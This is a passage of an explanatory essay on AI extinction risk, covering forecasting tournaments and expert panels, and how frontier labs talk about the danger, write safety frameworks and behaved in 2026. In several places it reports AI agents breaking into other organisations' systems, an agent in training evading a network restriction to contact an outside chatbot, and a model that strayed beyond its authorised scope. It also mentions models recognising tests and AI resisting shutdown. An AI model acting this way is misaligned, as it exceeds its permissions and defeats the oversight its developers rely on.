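One reply to Bensinger is that many researchers don't really believe the 10%. They distrust long abstract arguments with little data behind them, and they enter a number because a survey asks for one. That would explain their calm at least as well as his account does, and it fits the finding that so few researchers name extinction as their biggest worry. But the disagreement would then mostly shift to how much an abstract argument should count when the data may come too late. Bensinger's account rests mostly on his own impressions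 of the field, and as far as I know nobody has measured how many researchers it describes.

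## Do debate and new evidence bring forecasters closer together?

If worried and unworried people disagree about particular premises, debate or new evidence could in principle settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tested both since 2022. Its participants debated for months and hardly changed one another's minds. Events seem to have changed their views more, at least about how fast AI is improving and how much it will matter.

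### Four months of argument for money

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They predicted the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, then revised their forecasts and written explanations in teams. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so each participant also had to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who guessed best scored highest. The institute calls this reciprocal scoring.

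Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
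| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither outcome covers a takeover that leaves most people alive. Some participants thought extinction unlikely because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them, but this is not a reason to think a takeover unlikely.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides barely converged, even though participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

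The format may have been partly to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls a team of "mostly anonymous usernames" and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

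People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. So part of the disagreement probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general, and an argument about AI is unlikely to change that view.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. This would be a reason to trust low estimates if reciprocal scoring identified good long-range forecasters, but nobody knows yet whether it does. Superforecasters beat experts at the task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

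After the tournament, the organisers asked how the estimates would change if AGI arrived by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and gave 3% for extinction by 2200. The experts raised their 2100 estimate from 2% to 6%, and gave 7% for 2200. Between the original 2100 estimates and the conditional 2200 ones, the experts' odds fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to about two and a half times, but the gap grew from under 2 percentage points to 4. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about when AGI would arrive and how long its effects would take, but plenty of disagreement remained.

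The two groups agreed much more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending, and only in the survey after the tournament.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months wasn't enough time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and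 11 worried experts. They found the experts through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, and the ratio of the odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Little of this change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

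Rosenberg and colleagues had four hypotheses about why the two groups disagreed.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the worried and sceptical groups hadn't engaged properly or hadn't understood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Institute's summary pointed out that the worried group began its own case by saying that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics left this out when they described the worried position. People have made a similar objection to Carlsmith's six premises, so the sceptics may have missed something that matters a lot to the other side.

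The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. This explained little of the gap.

Different expectations about the long run explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried 88%). But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years.

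The thousand-year question changed the outcome as well as the deadline, so the forecasters may still disagree about the danger itself and not only about its date. The original question counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The later one included misery and much smaller losses of life, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from the longer period. The date also matters a lot in practice, because people who have four centuries to prepare can reasonably leave most of the work to their descendants.

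Rosenberg and colleagues found that views about AI often rested on wider views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

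Readers of the summary discussed that last difference. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who says that such things have never happened. Another agreed that this probably explained it, but said that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, it probably isn't good enough. The second reader seems right that having more to prove doesn't make the worried group's argument more reliable. But the sceptics' habit of expecting little change, which works well in most years, fails when something new happens, and that is the case people are arguing about.

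The sceptics weren't complacent. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many found their own estimates worryingly high.

### Which events would change their minds?

The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than any theory. Years without one would reassure the worried group.

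For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to this question would be expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This sounds hopeless, but an average of this kind can hide large movements. Suppose a worried person now says 20% and a sceptic 1%, and both see an even chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities:

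| | Worried | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Testers find them | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| Testers don't | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The average of 28 and 10 is 19, so the expected gap hasn't changed, although one of the two answers would nearly halve it. Each person's present estimate has to be the average of what they would think after each answer. So if they agree about how likely each answer is, and the worried person stays the more worried either way, the expected gap can't shrink, whatever the numbers. The institute similarly argues that if a single question were likely to settle much of a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less.

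A more serious obstacle is that the groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy over the next few years are often debated, but they weren't strong cruxes for either group. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is sensible if the peers have seen new evidence, but it could also prevent either group from changing its views if everyone waits for their peers to change first.

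The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than anything that existed in 2023. It still falls short of their crux, because breaking into a company doesn't show that agents can survive on their own and resist being shut down. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### Newcomers are easier to persuade

People who had not spent years on the subject changed their views more readily at an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

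Of the 89 people who estimated existential risk both times, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved into the next one.

| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
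|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The "experts" gave themselves that label, and only two of them changed their estimates, so the fall in that group's estimates means little. The pattern is clearer in the other three groups, whose estimates diverged. The estimates were similar before the event, but afterwards people who had known less were more worried than those who had known more. The event also made people more worried on average.

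The audience was self-selected, and many people may have come because they were already worried. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people who analysed the results. The study had no sceptical speaker for comparison, and one given the same amount of time might have moved newcomers just as far the other way.

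### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

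Both groups badly underestimated AI progress on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
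| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four actual results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. Together, the results favour the experts' picture of AI progress, but by much less than the factor of about 65 that would apply if the results were independent, because all four came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

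But the experts may have done well on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly. That expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger.

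These results are weak evidence about who is right about extinction. The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Somebody could be wrong about how soon a computer would win a mathematics medal and still be right that people would contain a dangerous AI, the step that Good Judgment's superforecasters were most confident about. The results do weaken the argument for trusting low estimates because superforecasters have a better record, since their record on AI so far is worse.

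More answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### The same people, nine months later

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, it questions the same people repeatedly, and it is due to run for three years. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and a large group from the general public.

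The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) disagreed widely from the beginning. A quarter of them put the chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. The paper found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all made the same forecast.

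The experts' professions explained very little of their disagreement. The institute compared the four kinds of expert in pairs on every question about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance would produce about 5%. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than people in the AI industry. But only 20 of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so this is weak evidence about the frontier labs.

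The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the first and eighth waves of the institute's survey. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

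This is the clearest sign of convergence in any of these studies, and the experts also moved closer to one another. The share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But about three quarters of participants ended within a point of where they had started, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The scale also measures importance, not harm, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to end civilisation could both answer 10.

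Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some measures. Their median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they also expected it slightly earlier, in 2047 instead of 2050. That difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since their median forecasts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

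The AGI dates need some care because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take ten years to agree should answer 2050. The problem was worse with an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that a percentage of panellists is not a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

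The objection is right. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 10% to call it rapid if it doesn't. They should then expect 26% of the panel to call it rapid, not 20%. With less agreement in the panel, the two numbers could be much further apart. Some panellists may also have misread the question and given the probability anyway, so nobody can tell what the 23% meant. The institute had a reason for the wording, because it can score the forecasts in 2030 by counting votes, even if people are still arguing about whether progress was rapid.

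The panel's catastrophe forecasts don't have this fault. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked the question for each of two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

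| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 almost match those from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.13% and experts gave 12% for the same threshold. So changing the assumed speed of AI progress is enough to move the median expert's forecast most of the way between those two figures. But speed can't fully explain the earlier gap, because the sceptics and the worried in the 2023 collaboration both expected very capable AI this century. The panel's experts are also different from the tournament's, so its figures don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022.

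The institute's summary gives these catastrophe medians only for experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the experts gave 62%.

The tenth wave covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts in which rapid progress adds ten years to life expectancy. Panellists therefore expect people to gain a great deal in the scenario they consider most dangerous.

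In their written explanations of their catastrophe forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before one that large could happen.

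## How do the frontier labs differ in what they say and do about the risk?

Forecasts of catastrophe depend partly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In 2026 the five companies behaved more alike than their statements about the danger would suggest.

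### What the companies say about the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people could lose control of AI, and both connect this risk to recursive self-improvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their warnings. OpenAI has written that careless self-improvement could lead to "humans losing practical control over AI development", and Anthropic expects that misalignment could compound as models build their successors. Neither company concludes that it should stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

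Anthropic's warnings are mostly about later models, and it is much calmer about the ones it already has, so a journalist could accurately quote it as alarmed or as reassuring. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also listed ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it thinks. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

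Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal in July 2026 called "A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age". According to an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, he expects AGI in a few years, with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and wants a global watchdog led by the United States. That implies he doesn't think companies can manage the danger alone. But a watchdog led by one of the two main rivals may be hard to make global, and according to the column, Beijing already suspects the United States of trying to make its lead permanent.

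In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published a manifesto arguing that people overstate the dangers of AI, and that the greater danger is a single company or government controlling it. He is an odd person to make this argument, since he holds a majority of the votes at Meta. LeCun has a similar fear. Concentrated power and loss of control over AI require opposite policies. If loss of control is the main problem, it is reckless to publish a very capable model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall it. If concentrated power is the main problem, strict licensing could make things worse by leaving the technology to the few companies that qualify. Zuckerberg's argument shows that caution can do harm, but it doesn't show that the danger of losing control is small.

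Elon Musk of xAI has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that people would lose control of AI in about ten years, but he keeps building it because he thinks it could bring enormous abundance.

### When a company's own rules require it to stop

Most frontier labs have published a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In early versions of its framework, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

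Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

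Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Everyone else is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

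If a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind, Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither promise applies. Amodei describes roughly this kind of race, in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic no longer has to pause in this situation, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

The threshold for automated research is also hard to apply. AI can meet it by doubling the overall rate of progress, so that one year brings what used to take two. If companies normally triple their computing power each year, and better algorithms triple what they get out of it, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9. A year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. In July Anthropic clarified that AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

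On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published test results for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But they show how much depends on Anthropic's own judgement, because the company decides whether it has reached the threshold, how close its rivals are and whether its safety argument is strong enough.

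The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the best outside comparison of these frameworks. Its reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisers, and couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. Meta has published more detail about the threats it considers but needs a way to audit compliance. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

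Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, a change described as "moving the goalposts", according to findings reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, partly defends Anthropic's change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, including in response to less careful rivals. That's true, but it means the original promise was weaker than many people thought. The old wording still had some value, because a company that has promised to stop has to explain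 itself publicly if it doesn't.

### What the companies did in 2026

Companies with very different views of the danger had similar failures, so worrying about loss of control evidently didn't prevent them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August, and Google confirmed in September that three of its own cases had affected corporate systems.

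OpenAI made the most abrupt changes. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected organisations, and the version for the public refuses advanced hacking requests. The release is consistent with the framework, which requires adequate safeguards rather than a halt, but it makes safety depend on whether those safeguards work.

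On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

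On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks for its next model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

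Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the six-week delay.

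Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks this falls far short of what is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, Anthropic could be doing far too little even if it is sincere.

Both companies also keep giving more of their research to AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was adding to its systems in November. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 workdays of labour for every human workday. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide what to release. But both companies have warned that people may stop being able to follow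 the research, and competition is pushing the companies towards that situation.

Google has shown less sign of slowing down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement. Although Zuckerberg has doubts about the danger, he said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

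| Company | Account of the danger | Written framework | Conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could escape human control, but developers can make the risk small | Promises to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Delayed its next training run by at least six weeks; gave AI more of its research |
| OpenAI | Careless self-improvement could cost people control | High and Critical levels; leaders can override safety advisers | Released its first Critical model with restrictions; paused training; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
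| Google DeepMind | AGI is a few years away and needs a global watchdog | Covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use; unclear who can halt a release | Confirmed three security incidents; released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn |
| Meta | Fears are overstated; concentrated control is worse | More detail on threats; lacks auditing | Disclosed a breach; says it delayed Muse |
| xAI | Musk expects people to lose control in about ten years | Thresholds with no procedure linking them to release | Musk endorsed slower development; reviewers found no meaningful safety team |
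| Mistral | Leaders play down the danger and sometimes dismiss it | No full framework | Sought defence partnerships |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | Largely defer to government guidance | No published frameworks | Z.ai and Alibaba disclosed more than DeepSeek |

### How much the independent grades can show

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

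Those scores have hardly changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), when they were 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. Between the two editions Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the reviewers urged it to reverse that decision, yet its score fell by only 0.01. An overall grade can evidently stay almost the same despite a change that the reviewers consider important. xAI's score fell more, from 1.17 to the 0.65 reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

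The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral about AI risk. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and the reviewers for its index included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who both think the danger is severe. No company got more than a C- in "existential safety", one of the six areas graded. Someone who shares LeCun's views would give that area little weight and might grade the companies more generously. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, since a strict marker lowers everybody's. But companies also get credit for disclosure, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly.

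The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' responses to it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

A company might exaggerate the danger of AI for several reasons. Bender and Hanna charge that frightening stories make AI products look powerful. A reputation for taking the danger seriously could also help a company recruit researchers who are worried about AI. It could also use public fear to get laws that hurt its competitors, a form of regulatory capture.

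The most specific charge is regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that if laws cover only frontier labs that can afford large legal teams, those labs will write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor, so Le Pogam's objection still has some merit.

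Anthropic's lobbying has also drawn criticism. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, critics said, made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei's proposals in November were much stricter. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and he would let regulators stop a company from training a model or using it internally. These rules would restrict Anthropic too, which is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, although supporting a proposal is much easier than obeying a law.

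The opposite charge is that companies play down the danger to protect their business. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips the labs depend on, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". Meta has promoted open models, a strategy that strict safety rules would make hard to sustain. The *AI Safety Index* found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

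A company would gain most by making AI in general sound frightening and its own products sound safe, since people have to trust a product before they buy it. Anthropic came close to this when it told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement. OpenAI's conduct in September fits this theory less well, because the company gave its flagship model the most alarming label available and then shelved the successor.

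### Telling sincerity from strategy

An action is evidence that a company believes its own warnings only if a company that didn't believe them would be less likely to take it. A speech about extinction is therefore weak evidence, and a delay that loses the company money or its technical lead over competitors is better evidence, especially if outsiders can verify the delay and nobody forced it.

Racing to build advanced AI is weak evidence that a company is insincere about the risk, because someone who thinks the technology is dangerous and that others will build it anyway may conclude that a careful company should get there first. Sincerity is therefore hard to test, since the same belief can justify both slowing down and speeding up. A company's behavior when it is well ahead should be more informative, because it can't blame its competitors as easily then.

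Anthropic may have been in that position in early 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very critical of the company, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated that this probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. He also cites Anthropic's support for export controls, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its dispute with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them.

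The policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists evidence to the contrary, including Anthropic's computing deals worth $500 billion, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its weaker promise on pausing. These show that Anthropic's concern about the danger has not kept it from competing hard, but they don't prove that its warnings are a pretence, because a sincere company might do most of these things if it thought it had to stay in the race.

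The six-week delay is harder to judge. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, that outsiders won't see training start, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. But it also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, and Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow it relative to competitors. This makes it more likely that the delay was real and that Anthropic expected it to hurt its business.

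Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but that is weak evidence of what the delay cost. Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because they were joining a major stock index. In September, by contrast, calls for slower development had led investors to sell technology shares while both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, according to Business Today. That timing makes it less likely that the warnings were meant to please investors.

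OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than its training pauses that it takes the risk seriously. It announced the pauses after an embarrassing attack and during a public row, when even a cynical company would have wanted to look responsible. It was under the same pressure when it shelved Astra, but it gave up revenue from a model it had planned to release within weeks. Even so, OpenAI may have shelved an agent that ignored its instructions simply to avoid another expensive accident, without believing that AI could cause extinction.

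Independent evaluators inside the companies could answer some of these questions by checking when training starts and whether other work is hidden under the exemption for safety research. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January 2027. If independent evaluators found those safeguards inadequate while Google or OpenAI was pulling ahead, Anthropic's decision about whether to extend the delay would be much better evidence than its statements so far.

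## Do people inside the labs agree with their employers?

Lawyers and press officers review AI companies' statements about danger, so employees who speak for themselves may be a better guide to what people at the labs believe. In 2026, hundreds of employees spoke out under their own names. Those who broke with their employers mostly objected that the companies keep building AI, not that they deny the danger.

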